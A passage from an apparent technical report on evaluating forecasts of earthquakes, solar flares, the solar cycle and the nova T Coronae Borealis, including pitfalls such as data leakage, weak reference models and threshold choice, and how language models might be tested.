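Damaging earthquakes matter most, but these tests contain very few of them. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. A region with 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in a decade should have about four of magnitude 6 or more, and roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one of magnitude 7 or more. California had five of magnitude 6 or more between 2011 and 2020. Two of them, including the largest at magnitude 7.1, struck near Ridgecrest within two days of each other. Italy's first five-year test had only 14 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more.

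The New Zealand results suggest how uncertain a comparison based on five earthquakes would be. A forecast based on past earthquakes beat the uniform one there by 0.22 ± 0.12. With the same scatter from one earthquake to the next, the margin of error would be about ±0.3 for 40 earthquakes and at least ±0.8 for five. For the difference to be distinguishable from chance, a forecast would typically need a rate more than double its rival's where the large earthquakes struck. Strader and colleagues therefore decline to judge how well the California models forecast large earthquakes.

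Testers can check forecasts against more large earthquakes if the forecasts cover the whole world, which has more than 100 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or above in a typical year. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that in a two-year global test, a forecast that combined data on past earthquakes with measurements of ground deformation did better than versions based on either alone. Combined forecasts had not shown this improvement in California. However, a global test may hide a forecast's weaknesses in a particular region.

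### Aftershocks and the choice of reference

Earthquakes are much easier to forecast just after another earthquake. The standard model of this is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, in which every earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more in turn. In its simplest form, the expected rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ k(m_i) g(t − t_i)

where μ is a constant background rate and the sum covers all earlier earthquakes. The factor k(m_i) grows exponentially with the magnitude of each one, and g falls with the time since it occurred, roughly in inverse proportion. Ten days after a mainshock, its aftershocks are therefore about a tenth as frequent as after one day. The full model also makes the rate fall with distance.

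The gain from such a model depends heavily on what the tester compares it with. Rhoades and colleagues tested ETAS on New Zealand aftershocks of magnitude 3.95 or more, comparing it with a fixed map of past earthquakes and with the same kind of map updated daily. The figures in brackets convert each gain into how many times higher ETAS's rate was, in effect, than the reference map's for a typical earthquake.

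| Aftershock sequence | Gain over the fixed map | Gain over the daily map |
|---|---|---|
| Canterbury, six months from September 2010 | almost 7 (nearly 1,000 times) | about 4.5 (90 times) |
| Kaikōura, three months from November 2016 | about 6 (400 times) | about 4 (55 times) |

Just adding the latest earthquakes to the map removes a large part of ETAS's advantage. Even the daily map is a weak reference, because it does not account for aftershocks becoming less frequent over time. A new model meant to forecast earthquakes after a mainshock should have to beat ETAS itself.

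The same problem can make a worthless prediction scheme look impressive. Suppose a region has a 0.2% chance of a magnitude 5 earthquake in an ordinary week but a 6% chance in the week after another one. Someone monitors the water level in wells and announces a week-long alarm whenever it jumps. Shaking from magnitude 5 earthquakes causes the jumps, so every alarm comes just after such an earthquake.

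Of 100 alarms based on well levels, six have been followed by another magnitude 5 earthquake. A reference model that ignores clustering predicts 0.2, so the scheme seems to do 30 times better than chance, with odds of about one in 13 million of getting six or more successes by luck. A reference model that includes clustering predicts six, because the well levels contain no information beyond the fact that there has just been an earthquake. Revealing this requires a reference model that includes clustering. Registering the alarms in advance would not be enough, because their hit rate is real and would continue in future data.

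### Next-day forecasts

The largest registered test of clustering models ran in California from August 2007 to August 2018. Twenty-seven models produced more than 50,000 next-day forecasts, and 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred. According to *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* (2026), about a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95% with their magnitudes. The magnitude result is less impressive because almost all earthquake models use the same rule for how frequency falls with magnitude. The poor result on numbers is consistent with Bayona's earlier, preliminary analysis, *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California*, which found that most models forecast too many earthquakes, especially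 in quiet periods.

The 2026 study by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues also reports that newer models, and those calibrated on smaller earthquakes, did best. The evidence for the second finding is weaker, because the study's supplement compares matching pairs of models that used earthquakes of either magnitude 2 and above or magnitude 3 and above, and the differences were not statistically significant. The supplement also reports that system failures permanently destroyed some of the forecasts, mostly after 2016.

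Italy's shorter test of next-day forecasts ran from 2009 to 2014 and covered 97 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, including a sequence in the Emilia region that killed 27 people. Taroni and colleagues found that the next-day forecasts were consistent with the number and magnitudes of the earthquakes, and that one version of ETAS was also consistent with their locations. None of the three-month forecasts, which didn't account for clustering, was consistent with the observations.

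Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) released the California forecasts in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, so developers can compare new models with predictions that nobody could have adjusted after the earthquakes. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a newer model that combines ETAS with a detailed model of California's faults. The newer model beat the older ones in most periods, but not during swarms (earthquake clusters without a clear mainshock), when the older models included a more flexible component. The comparison gives the newer model an advantage because its developers, unlike those of the older models, could have known about the earthquakes in the test.

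### Neural networks against ETAS

ETAS has only about ten adjustable parameters, and seismologists know that some of its assumptions are wrong. For example, it usually spreads aftershocks evenly in all directions, although they tend to line up along faults. A neural network could in principle learn such patterns from the growing catalogues of small earthquakes.

Several machine-learning papers had reported success at forecasting earthquakes, but Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, found serious flaws in the benchmark those papers used. The benchmark covers Japan from 1990 to 2020 but leaves out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, which omits the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake and most of its aftershocks. It also alternates between training and test periods instead of placing all the test data after the training data. If a large earthquake falls in a test period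 and its aftershocks fall in the next training period, the training data reveal that the large earthquake occurred. None of the papers compared its model with ETAS.

Stockman and colleagues made that comparison for five neural models, using California earthquakes from 1971 to 2021 and testing only on years after the training period. None outperformed ETAS overall. Some predicted the timing of earthquakes about as well as ETAS and did better in quiet periods, when ETAS assumes a constant background rate. They did worst after large earthquakes, when forecasts matter most, and ETAS always predicted locations better.

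Two of the five neural models could generate complete daily forecasts. On the catalogue for the whole state, ETAS was consistent with the number of earthquakes on 95.8% of days and with their locations on 92.0%. The two neural models were consistent with the number on about 86% and 87% of days, and with the locations on about 69% and 89%. On some of the other catalogues, one of the two neural models failed on nearly every day.

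These results count against the five designs more than against neural networks in general. None of the five used the magnitudes of earlier earthquakes, which largely determine how many aftershocks follow, and some used only the last 20 earthquakes. Stockman and colleagues recommend building in magnitudes, longer memory and the established laws of aftershocks. The neural model in *Forecasting the 2016-2017 Central Apennines Earthquake Sequence with a Neural Point Process* (2023), which predicts only timing, did about as well as ETAS on Italian earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above. It did better than ETAS when the catalogue included smaller earthquakes, because gaps in the record of these reduced ETAS's accuracy more. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) also uses ETAS as its reference, so comparisons with ETAS are becoming more common. But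 the Californian and Italian comparisons are backtests, and the hybrids' failure in California shows that an advantage in a backtest can easily disappear.

### Where language models would fit in

None of the registered experiments described here included a language model, and all of them began years before the release of ChatGPT. A language model could take part without filling in 315,000 cells if a tester asked it each week for the probability of at least one magnitude 5 earthquake in each of 50 regions. The tester would run ETAS on the same data at the same time. If λ is the number of earthquakes expected under ETAS, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), so an expected 0.05 earthquakes becomes a 4.9% chance.

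Such a test would need ETAS as its reference, because access to news alone could produce an enormous gain. A language model without search is like the fixed map in New Zealand. Its forecasts may reflect roughly how often a region has earthquakes, but not that a large one struck yesterday. A model with search can retrieve news of the mainshock, and may also retrieve the aftershock forecast that the US Geological Survey publishes. Copying that forecast could be enough for it to beat the first model by as much as ETAS beat the fixed map.

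## Solar flare forecasts checked over 26 years

Large earthquakes are so rare that a decade of registered forecasts may not be enough to show whether the forecasts have skill. Strong solar flares are more common, and an official US forecaster has published a daily probability for them since the 1990s. A 2025 study scored these forecasts.

A solar flare is a sudden burst of radiation from the Sun. It occurs when magnetic fields, usually around a group of sunspots, become unstable and release energy. The radiation takes about eight minutes to reach Earth and is the first sign of the flare, so a useful warning has to come before the flare. Strong flares disrupt radio communication on the sunlit side of Earth, and the eruptions that often accompany them can endanger satellites and astronauts.

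Satellites measure a flare's peak X-ray strength, which determines whether it is class A, B, C, M or X. Each class starts at ten times the strength of the one before. M-class flares start at 0.00001 watts per square meter. X-class flares start at 0.0001 and have no upper limit.

The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center forecasts the chance of at least one M-class flare, and of at least one X-class flare, on each of the next three days. It has not published its method in detail, but Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, outline the main steps. Forecasters classify each sunspot group and look up how often groups of that type have flared. They adjust this base rate for recent flares and changes in the group, then combine the groups' probabilities into one for the whole Sun. If two groups had independent chances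 of 20% and 10%, for example, the combined chance would be 28%.

### From probabilities to warnings

A satellite operator deciding whether to act on a forecast usually chooses a threshold and treats any probability at or above it as a warning. The hit rate is the share of flare days that had a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of days without a flare that had a warning. The true skill statistic is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always warns, never warns or warns at random scores about 0.

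Suppose flares occur on 20 of 1,000 days, and a forecaster warns on 100 days and catches 15 of the flare days. The hit rate is 75%. The other 85 warnings fall on the 980 quiet days, so the false alarm rate is 8.7% and the true skill statistic is about 0.66. Only 15% of the warnings are right. A forecaster who never warns is right on 98% of days, compared with 91% for the first forecaster, but has a true skill statistic of 0.

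The choice of threshold can change these figures greatly. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance of a flare on 10 days, 11% on 90 days, 2% on 200 days and 0.1% on 700 days. If these groups contain 5, 10, 4 and 1 flare days respectively, the forecasts are well calibrated.

| Threshold | Days with warnings | Flare days caught | False alarm rate | True skill statistic | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
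| 50% | 10 | 5 of 20 | 0.5% | 0.24 | 50% |
| 10% | 100 | 15 of 20 | 8.7% | 0.66 | 15% |
| 2% | 300 | 19 of 20 | 28.7% | 0.66 | 6% |
| 0% (always warn) | 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 2% triples the number of warnings but leaves the true skill statistic unchanged. The 200 extra days each have a 2% chance of a flare, the same as the base rate, so warning on them raises the hit rate and the false alarm rate by 20 percentage points each. For a calibrated forecast, the statistic is therefore highest when the threshold is close to the base rate.

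Choosing the threshold this way means treating a missed flare as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, because there are 49 quiet days for every flare day. Users may weigh these errors differently. For example, if being caught outside during a flare is 20 times as bad for an astronaut crew as taking shelter, they should shelter whenever the chance of a flare exceeds 5%.

Models with equal scores can also perform very differently. *How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model* (2021) gives an example of two models that both score 0.8. One predicts 80 of 100 flares with no false alarms, while the other predicts 90 but raises 500 false alarms.

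### The official forecasts from 1998 to 2024

Camporeale and Berger compared the Center's forecasts with the flares recorded on 9,828 days. M-class flares occurred on 2,021 of those days (20.6%) and X-class flares on 254 (2.6%). The Center issued every forecast in advance, so this is a prospective test, although the researchers chose the scores and thresholds afterwards.

The one-day forecasts for M-class flares were well calibrated, but the three-day forecasts tended to be too high. For example, when the Center gave an 80% chance, a flare occurred only about 60% of the time. X-class forecasts above 20% were also generally too high, but there were few of them, so their calibration is uncertain.

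The Center's one-day forecasts of M-class flares had a Brier score of 0.11 (lower is better), while a constant forecast of 20.6% would have scored 0.16. For X-class flares, the Center's forecasts scored 0.02, while a constant forecast of 2.6% would have scored 0.025. The published scores have only two decimals, so they don't show how large the Center's advantage was.

Camporeale and Berger also tested several simple methods. Persistence predicts a flare if one of the same class occurred on the current day. It has some skill because flares cluster. After a day with an M-class flare, another occurs the next day more than half the time. For X-class flares, the figure is about 20%. Three statistical models used only the sunspot number and the number of days since the last flare. The one they call climatology looked up how often flares had occurred on similar days, while naive Bayes and logistic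 regression calculated a probability with a simple formula. They refitted these three models every month on earlier data only. They also tested an average of the simple methods.

The table gives the true skill statistic for one-day forecasts, first with a 50% threshold and then with the threshold that gave each method its best score.

| Forecast | M-class, 50% | M-class, best threshold | X-class, 50% | X-class, best threshold |
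|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Persistence | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Climatology | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.54 | – | 0.42 |
| Average of simple methods | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

With a 50% threshold, persistence, naive Bayes and the average all beat the official forecast. The differences were small for M-class flares but not for X-class flares, where the official forecast correctly predicted 8% of flare days and persistence 21%. Persistence also beat the official forecast two and three days ahead.

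With the best thresholds, the official forecast came first for both classes at all three lead times, by a narrow margin for M-class flares and a wide one for X-class flares. But its best threshold for X-class flares was 5%, and 93% of the resulting warnings were false. Persistence still did better on the critical success index, which divides the number of correct warnings by the number of days with a warning, a flare or both. For X-class flares one day ahead, persistence scored 0.12, and the official forecast scored 0.07 with either threshold.

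Camporeale and Berger conclude that the official forecasts do not outperform simple methods. This holds for anyone who treats a probability of 50% or more as a prediction of a flare, which they expect most users to do because the Center's website gives no other threshold. But 50% is a poor threshold for X-class flares. Even the day after one, the chance of another is only about 20%, so a calibrated forecast would almost never reach 50%.

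The official forecast was also the best at ranking days by risk. For a randomly chosen pair of days, one with an X-class flare and one without, it gave the flare day the higher probability about 87% of the time, counting ties as half. The average of the simple methods did so 80% of the time, and persistence 60%. The human forecasters and their sunspot classes therefore seem to add information, at least for X-class flares.

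The best thresholds, 20% for M-class and 5% for X-class flares, are almost exactly those that would suit a calibrated forecast. The base rates were 20.6% and 2.6%, and the Center's one-day X-class forecasts go straight from 2% to 5%, so 5% is the first available value above the X-class base rate. The study mistakenly treats these low thresholds as evidence of poor calibration, on the grounds that a calibrated forecast should do best near 50%.

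### First flares and all-clears

An overall score can hide failures at the times that matter most to astronauts. Camporeale and Berger looked at days that followed more than 30 days without an X-class flare. With a 5% threshold, the official forecast caught 56 of the 66 flare days in this group but gave 1,257 false alarms, so only 4% of its warnings were right.

The evaluation also covered the three days after each X-class flare, when mission planners want to know whether astronauts can safely go outside. Of 614 cases without another X-class flare, the forecast gave the all-clear in only 38.

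Much of this second failure comes from the threshold. X-class flares occurred in about 20% of this group's cases, so a 5% threshold was bound to produce warnings almost every time. A higher threshold would have given more all-clears but missed more flares, which planners may not accept. The few all-clears were reliable, as only one of the 39 preceded a flare.

### Near-copies in the archive

Developers usually train machine-learning systems for flare forecasting on images of the Sun's magnetic field or on measurements taken from them. NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory has supplied such images since 2010. Most developers test their systems on archived data, where it is easy to leak answers by accident.

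A sunspot region can stay in view for almost two weeks and changes little from one image to the next. Suppose an archive has an image every 12 minutes, each labeled by whether a flare occurs in the next 24 hours. A single flare then gives as many as 120 consecutive images the same label. If a developer randomly puts 80% of the images in the training set, there is a 96% chance that at least one of a test image's two immediate neighbors is in the training set. A model can then score well by recognizing the region and repeating its label, which would not work for a new region.

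*How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model* measured the effect with a standard classifier. The average true skill statistic was 0.92 when the training and test data were random samples from the same period, and 0.60 when they came from different periods. Changes in solar activity between the periods may explain part of the drop, but its size shows how misleading a random split can be.

The effect is sometimes smaller. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Solar Flare Prediction*, trained an image-recognition network to predict flares of class C and above. It scored 0.762 on regions that also appeared in its training data and 0.734 on new ones. With about 3,000 observations in each test, this difference could be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues had kept only one quiet observation per region per day, which removed many of the near-copies.

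The remedy is to put all observations of a region in either the training data or the test data, or to test only on later years. *Advances and Challenges in Solar Flare Prediction* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one widely used public archive now comes divided by region.

### Flare systems built on language models

Two recent systems adapt language models to flare forecasting. The developers trained both on solar data rather than asking a chatbot for a forecast.

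In *JW-Flare*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts text and images, to answer "flare" or "none" for the next 24 hours. Each input contained 15 magnetic images from a three-hour period and two measurements per image, written as text. They used the archive divided by region. The version for X-class flares identified all 79 positive samples and had a true skill statistic of 0.95.

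This score is less impressive than it looks. The model also gave 937 false alarms, so fewer than 8% of its warnings were right, although 90% of the false alarms came before weaker flares. The 79 samples may also represent only a few flares, because one flare can supply many samples.

The score also can't be compared with the official forecast's 0.61, because JW-Flare forecasts for one region at a time and the Center forecasts for the whole Sun. JW-Flare's false alarm rate was 5% per region. If ten regions were in view and false alarms were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on 40% of days without an X-class flare.

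On data from January to June 2024, JW-Flare had a true skill statistic of 0.64, and 12% of its warnings were right. Shao, Wang and colleagues call this a significant decline and attribute it partly to the long gap since 2018, when the training data ended.

LLMFlareNet uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to process 24 hours of magnetic measurements. Its developers left most of BERT unchanged and trained only about 52,000 of the system's 46 million parameters. *Operational Solar Flare Forecasting System Using an Explainable Large Language Model* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 0.720 on archived data for flares of class M and above. When the researchers replaced BERT's learned weights with random ones, it still scored 0.686. The difference is smaller than the typical variation between their ten test sets, so the results give little evidence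 that BERT's training on text helps to predict flares.

### Archived scores and live forecasts

Li and colleagues then tested LLMFlareNet on daily data from February 2022 to June 2024, after its training period. Its scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, depending on which regions they included, and 74 to 81% of its warnings were false, compared with 43% on the archived data. Much of this increase occurred because strong flares were rarer in the daily data. The archived test was also easier because, if a region had flared on several days, the researchers kept only the data for its strongest flare, whereas the daily test kept every day.

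The daily test was still a backtest. Li and colleagues also chose the threshold afterwards, to maximize the true skill statistic. They did the same for two sets of rival forecasts, so the thresholds are fair. But the rival forecasts had been public at the time, while LLMFlareNet was designed with the advantage of hindsight.

The comparison included SolarFlareNet, an earlier system that publishes new forecasts online every day. Its developers had reported a score above 0.83 on archived data, but its published forecasts scored only 0.26 to 0.27 in the comparison. Leakage might explain some of the drop, but so might differences in the data. Berger (2026) points out in *Risk Mitigation and Resiliency Depend on Accurate and Reliable Space Weather Forecasting* that live systems have to work with noisy real-time data, while researchers can tune a model on cleaned-up archives.

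The other forecast compared with LLMFlareNet was an average of those submitted to NASA's Flare Scoreboard, which scored 0.50 to 0.58. LLMFlareNet's lead is weak evidence that it forecasts better, because the larger comparison contained only 20 cases with a strong flare. LLMFlareNet predicted 17 of them and the average predicted 14, with fewer false alarms. Shao, Liu and colleagues report that a similar Scoreboard average scored 0.77 in an earlier study of different days and regions. Scores from different samples are therefore a poor way to rank flare models.

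Forecasting systems can score higher in live operation than on archived data. Deep Flare Net, a Japanese system, scored 0.63 for flares of class C and above on archived data that its developers had split by date. It scored 0.70 in live operation from January 2019 to June 2020, when it caught 27 of 38 such flares. The Sun was quiet during that period, and only four M-class flares occurred. The system caught one of them and gave 28 false alarms, but four flares are too few to judge its skill at predicting strong flares.

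The Flare Scoreboard collects probabilities for M-class and stronger flares from research groups around the world and updates every day at midnight UTC. Developers can get better evidence by submitting a new model's forecasts there before the outcomes are known and comparing them with other models' forecasts for the same regions and days.

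## Predicted dates in astronomy: eclipses, the solar cycle and a nova

Flare forecasts reach only a few days ahead, but astronomers publish dates for some events years or centuries in advance. These dates vary greatly in accuracy. Eclipses happen at the predicted times. The current solar cycle peaked slightly earlier and was far stronger than an official panel had forecast. A star that one astronomer expected to erupt in 2024 had still not erupted in November 2026. A language model that had memorized the published dates would predict eclipses perfectly but do badly on the other two.

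### Eclipses

A solar eclipse occurs when the Moon passes between the Earth and the Sun and its shadow falls on the Earth. Astronomers predict eclipses by precisely measuring the positions and speeds of the Moon and planets, then using the laws of gravity to calculate their future positions in small steps. They look for new moons that fall close enough to the line between the Earth and the Sun, and work out where the shadow will cross the ground. NASA has published a list of every solar eclipse from 2000 BC to AD 3000.

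The least certain part of the calculation is the Earth's rotation, which is slowing at a slightly irregular rate. This affects where people will see an eclipse far in the future, but not whether it happens. A one-minute error in the rotation moves the shadow's path by a quarter of a degree of longitude, about 28 km at the equator.

The total eclipse of August 2, 2027 will last more than six minutes near Luxor, Egypt. A question about whether Luxor will go dark that day meets the formal requirements of a prospective test, but the answer has already leaked through NASA's list, astronomy books and travel advertisements. Using a skill score doesn't solve this problem, because the eclipse table used as the reference has a Brier score of practically zero, so a model has almost no room to improve on it.

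If there were no published tables, an eclipse question could test whether a model can find a pattern in a record of past eclipses, as Babylonian astronomers did more than 2,000 years ago. Similar eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years, 11 days and 8 hours, because the Sun, the Moon and the Moon's orbit then return to almost the same arrangement. The Earth makes a third of a turn in the extra eight hours, so each eclipse falls roughly 120 degrees west of the one before. The eclipse that crossed China on July 22, 2009 therefore has a successor over North Africa in 2027.

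Current models already know this rule, so a tester would have to invent a planet whose moon has different orbital periods. The answers could not have leaked, and a computer could check them immediately. But such a test would measure inference rather than forecasting. To test forecasting, a tester could ask whether clouds will hide the 2027 eclipse from Cádiz, in southern Spain.

### The official forecast of Solar Cycle 25

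The number of sunspots rises and falls over about 11 years, and strong flares are more common near the peak. Astronomers measure a cycle's strength by the highest value of the 13-month smoothed sunspot number.

An international panel led by NOAA and NASA forecast the size and date of the peak of Solar Cycle 25, which began in December 2019. In April 2019, the panel expected a peak of between 95 and 130, sometime between 2023 and 2026 (NOAA, *Solar Cycle 25 Preliminary Forecast*, 2019). In December, it forecast a peak of 115 in July 2025, give or take eight months (NOAA, *Solar Cycle 25 Forecast Update*, 2019), and narrowed the range for the size to 105 to 125 (NOAA, *Solar Cycle Progression*).

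The sunspot number peaked at 161 in October 2024, according to *Solar Cycle 25 reached its maximum in October 2024* by SIDC, the Belgian center that maintains the international sunspot number. The peak came a month before the panel's window opened and was 36 above the top of its range. The wider forecast from April would have been right about the date but still too low about the peak's height.

A tester also needs a rule for deciding when a cycle has peaked, because many cycles have more than one maximum. SIDC reported that the smoothed sunspot number reached a first, provisional maximum of 125.2 in June 2023. A test scored then would have placed the peak almost exactly at the edge of the panel's predicted range. SIDC expected a second, higher maximum, which came 16 months later.

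The panel's error of 46 can be compared with the errors of two simple forecasts. The average cycle peaks at 178, according to NOAA, and Cycle 24 peaked at about 116. Predicting the average (climatology) would have missed Cycle 25's peak by 17, and repeating Cycle 24's peak (persistence) would have missed it by 45. But climatology would have missed Cycle 24's peak by 62, so one cycle is not enough to choose between these two baselines, let alone between sophisticated methods.

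### Why one cycle cannot rank the methods

Karak (2026) collected more than 130 other forecasts of Cycle 25 in *Solar Cycle Prediction*. Their average was 132 and their standard deviation was 39. *Progress in Solar Cycle Predictions* (2020) had reported almost the same figures, 134 and 39, for a smaller set. Even forecasts of the same type differed widely. Two neural-network forecasts published in 2019 were 57 and 229.

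With so many forecasts, some were bound to be close by chance. If the forecasters had drawn their numbers at random from a bell curve with the same average and spread, about ten of the 130 would have landed within five points of 161. Some forecasters also made more than one attempt. Karak's table, for example, lists forecasts of both 110 and 159 from a single paper.

Comparing whole families of methods doesn't solve the problem. The approach with the best physical support uses the magnetic field near the Sun's poles around minimum activity, because the next cycle develops from this field. Forecasts based on it did better than others for Cycle 24. For Cycle 25 they averaged 122, farther from the outcome than the machine-learning forecasts, which averaged 133. Karak suggests this may be because some forecasters used the polar field before it had fully grown, and because the field is hard to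 measure from Earth. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them will take further cycles.

If two unbiased forecasting methods have typical errors of 25 and 35 sunspots, and their errors are independent, the better method will be closer to the truth in only about 61% of cycles. By a rough calculation, it would take about 25 cycles, or 275 years, for the better method to have a 95% chance of having the lower average squared error. Astronomers have numbered 25 cycles so far, starting in 1755.

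Developers can instead test their methods on past cycles, but they already know those outcomes. *Forecasting the solar cycle using variational data assimilation* (2025) describes a tool whose early version was used to register a forecast peak of 92 ± 10 for Cycle 25. Its developers later revised the tool and reran it from the conditions of December 2018, but by then the real cycle was close to its peak, so the rerun does not replace the registered forecast.

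Forecasts improved once the cycle was under way. The same paper reports that NOAA's October 2023 update predicted a peak of 153 ± 8 in September 2024, give or take five months. The actual peak fell just within these margins. However, the cycle had already been rising for almost four years when NOAA issued the update, so its success provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts made at the start.

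### The evidence for an eruption of T Coronae Borealis

T Coronae Borealis, or T CrB, is a pair of stars about 3,000 light-years away. One is a white dwarf, the small, dense remnant of a star, and it pulls gas from the other, a red giant. When enough gas has collected on the white dwarf, the gas explodes in a thermonuclear reaction called a nova, and the pair is about as bright as the North Star for a few days.

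Astronomers watched the nova T CrB erupt in 1866 and 1946, which suggests another eruption around 2026. Schaefer (2023), in *The recurrent nova T CrB had prior eruptions observed near December 1787*, argues from old records that it also erupted in 1217 and 1787. But the 80-year interval may not be reliable, because other recurrent novae erupt at uneven intervals. Schaefer (2023), in *The B & V Light Curves for Recurrent Nova T CrB*, notes that the longest gap between eruptions is 2.1, 2.9 and 3.7 times the shortest for three of them.

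The star's recent changes in brightness are further evidence, because they resemble those before the 1946 eruption. About ten years before that eruption, T CrB became brighter in blue light, probably because gas was reaching the white dwarf faster. It did so again around 2015. It also faded sharply in the year before the 1946 eruption, and it began to fade again in spring 2023.

These signs led to a series of predicted dates. *The Recurrent Nova TCrB* (Sello, 2026) lists most of them and adds another. The astronomers Gerardo Luna and Jean Schneider led or wrote two of the studies in the table.

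| Forecaster | Made in | Predicted eruption | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaefer | 2019 | August 2023 ± 12 months | Brightening since 2015 |
| Luna and colleagues | 2020 | 2023 to 2026 | Brightening since 2015 |
| Schaefer | March 2023 | July 2025 ± 16 months | Full comparison with the years before 1946 |
| Schaefer | June 2023 | May 2024 ± 4 months | Fading in 2023 |
| Schneider | 2024 | March 27 or November 10, 2025, or later | Whole number of orbits since 1946 |
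| Sello | July 2026 | February 26, 2027 ± 1 month | Formula fitted to the last two intervals |

Schaefer's narrowest forecast used the most recent evidence and failed badly. In *Is the Symbiotic Recurrent Nova T CrB Late?*, Merc, Wyrzykowski and colleagues (2025) found that the star's 2023 fading matched the one before 1946 in blue light but not in yellow-green light, where the earlier fading had been strongest. They conclude that such a fading does not reliably predict the date of an eruption.

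Schneider's dates are 227.6 days apart, the time the two stars take to orbit each other, and Sello gives each date an uncertainty of plus or minus eight days. An eruption at a random time would therefore have about a 7% chance of falling within eight days of one of the dates. No known mechanism ties eruptions to the orbit, and *Lack of Significant Orbital-Phase Locking in the Active Phases* (2026) found no significant link between the orbit and the star's bright phases.

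Sello's own date depends on a trend through two points, despite its apparent precision. The intervals before the 1866 and 1946 eruptions were 78.4 and 79.7 years. Extending them in a straight line gives about 81.1 years for the next interval, which is within about two weeks of the result from Sello's more elaborate formula.

T CrB still had not erupted when EarthSky's *When will the Blaze Star erupt?* (2026) appeared on November 3, or when Wood (2026) asked astronomers about it on November 15 in *Why hasn't the 'Blaze Star' exploded yet?*. Elizabeth Hays of NASA told Wood that she would be "a little surprised" if the star lasted until 2030 without erupting.

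### Scoring a date while nothing has happened

A tester can start scoring these forecasts before the eruption. The CRPS works well for this, with each date treated as a yes-or-no question: had the star erupted by then? As long as the star is quiet, the answer for every past date is no, so the penalty so far is

∫ F(t)² dt,

where F(t) is the forecast probability of an eruption by date t, and the integral runs from the day of the forecast to today. After an eruption, each later date adds (1 − F(t))² instead.

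If Schaefer's two 2023 forecasts are bell curves and the ± figures are standard deviations, then by November 15, 2026, the penalty was about 0.8 years for the forecast for July 2025 and about 2.3 years for the forecast for May 2024.

The logarithmic score also works when applied to the probability that the forecast gave to no eruption so far. That probability was about 15% for the July 2025 forecast (a penalty of 1.9) and less than one in a quadrillion for the May 2024 forecast (a penalty of about 37). AAVSO's *Blazed and Confused* (2025) reports that Schaefer never claimed such certainty and warned that the eruption could come early or late if the star behaved differently from how it did in 1946. A date with an error bar doesn't specify the chance of a large miss, so a tester should ask for a full set of probabilities, including one for "not before 2030".

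Scores calculated before the star erupts favor late predictions. Someone who predicted 2040 would have no penalty yet, and someone who said "never" would have none until the eruption. The tester should therefore choose the scoring dates in advance, not after seeing the current totals.

Forecasters can also update their probabilities as the wait goes on. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When will T Coronae Borealis next erupt as a nova?*, fitted a bell curve to three past intervals, with an average of 79.9 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. They then removed the part of the curve that had already passed:

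P(eruption between t₀ and t₁, given none by t₀) = (F(t₁) − F(t₀)) / (1 − F(t₀)).

With no eruption by July 11, 2026, this formula gave a 30% chance of one for the rest of the year and 57% for the following 12 months. By mid-November, it gave only about 10% for the rest of the year, because less time was left.

Pei and colleagues call these figures illustrative, and leaving out one interval at a time changes the 30% to values between 20% and 64%. Even that range may be too narrow, because one of the three intervals is the average of seven supposed cycles between 1217 and 1787, which hides any variation among them. If the true standard deviation were ten years, the chance for the rest of 2026 would have been about 4%. Pei and colleagues also consider the star's brightness. An eruption around December 2026 is plausible if the star's 2026 fading is the real warning sign, but if the white dwarf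 has collected less gas than it had by 1946, the eruption may not come until about 2029 or later.

### One eruption and calibration

Suppose one forecaster gave a 30% chance that the star would erupt in the second half of 2026 and another gave 10%. An eruption would be three times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, while no eruption would be only 1.3 times as likely under the second as under the first (90% against 70%). Neither result would show whether either forecaster is well calibrated.

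Asking for a new probability every month would produce dozens of forecasts, but they would all be about the same eruption. Pooling similar stars wouldn't help much either, because Merc and colleagues count only eleven known recurrent novae in the Milky Way.

### A screen for test questions

Before adding a question about a natural event to a test, a tester can ask:

1. **Can someone compute the answer from published tables?** If so, it is not a forecasting question. This rules out eclipses, sunrise times and the return of Halley's Comet in 2061. A few such questions can still serve as a check that a model can use its tools.
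2. **Is there a usable signal at this lead time?** Some method should be able to beat the base rate. Otherwise the question can test calibration but not resolution.
3. **Will enough similar events follow?** Telling two similar forecasters apart can take hundreds of independent events.

| Question | Computable from tables? | Usable signal? | Enough similar events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Luxor see a total eclipse on August 2, 2027? | Yes | Yes | Not needed for a lookup check |
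| Will Solar Cycle 26 peak above 150? | No | Some, mainly from around 2030 | No, one every 11 years |
| Will T CrB erupt before 2028? | No | Weak | No |
| Will it be warmer than usual in Paris in three days? | No | Strong | Yes |

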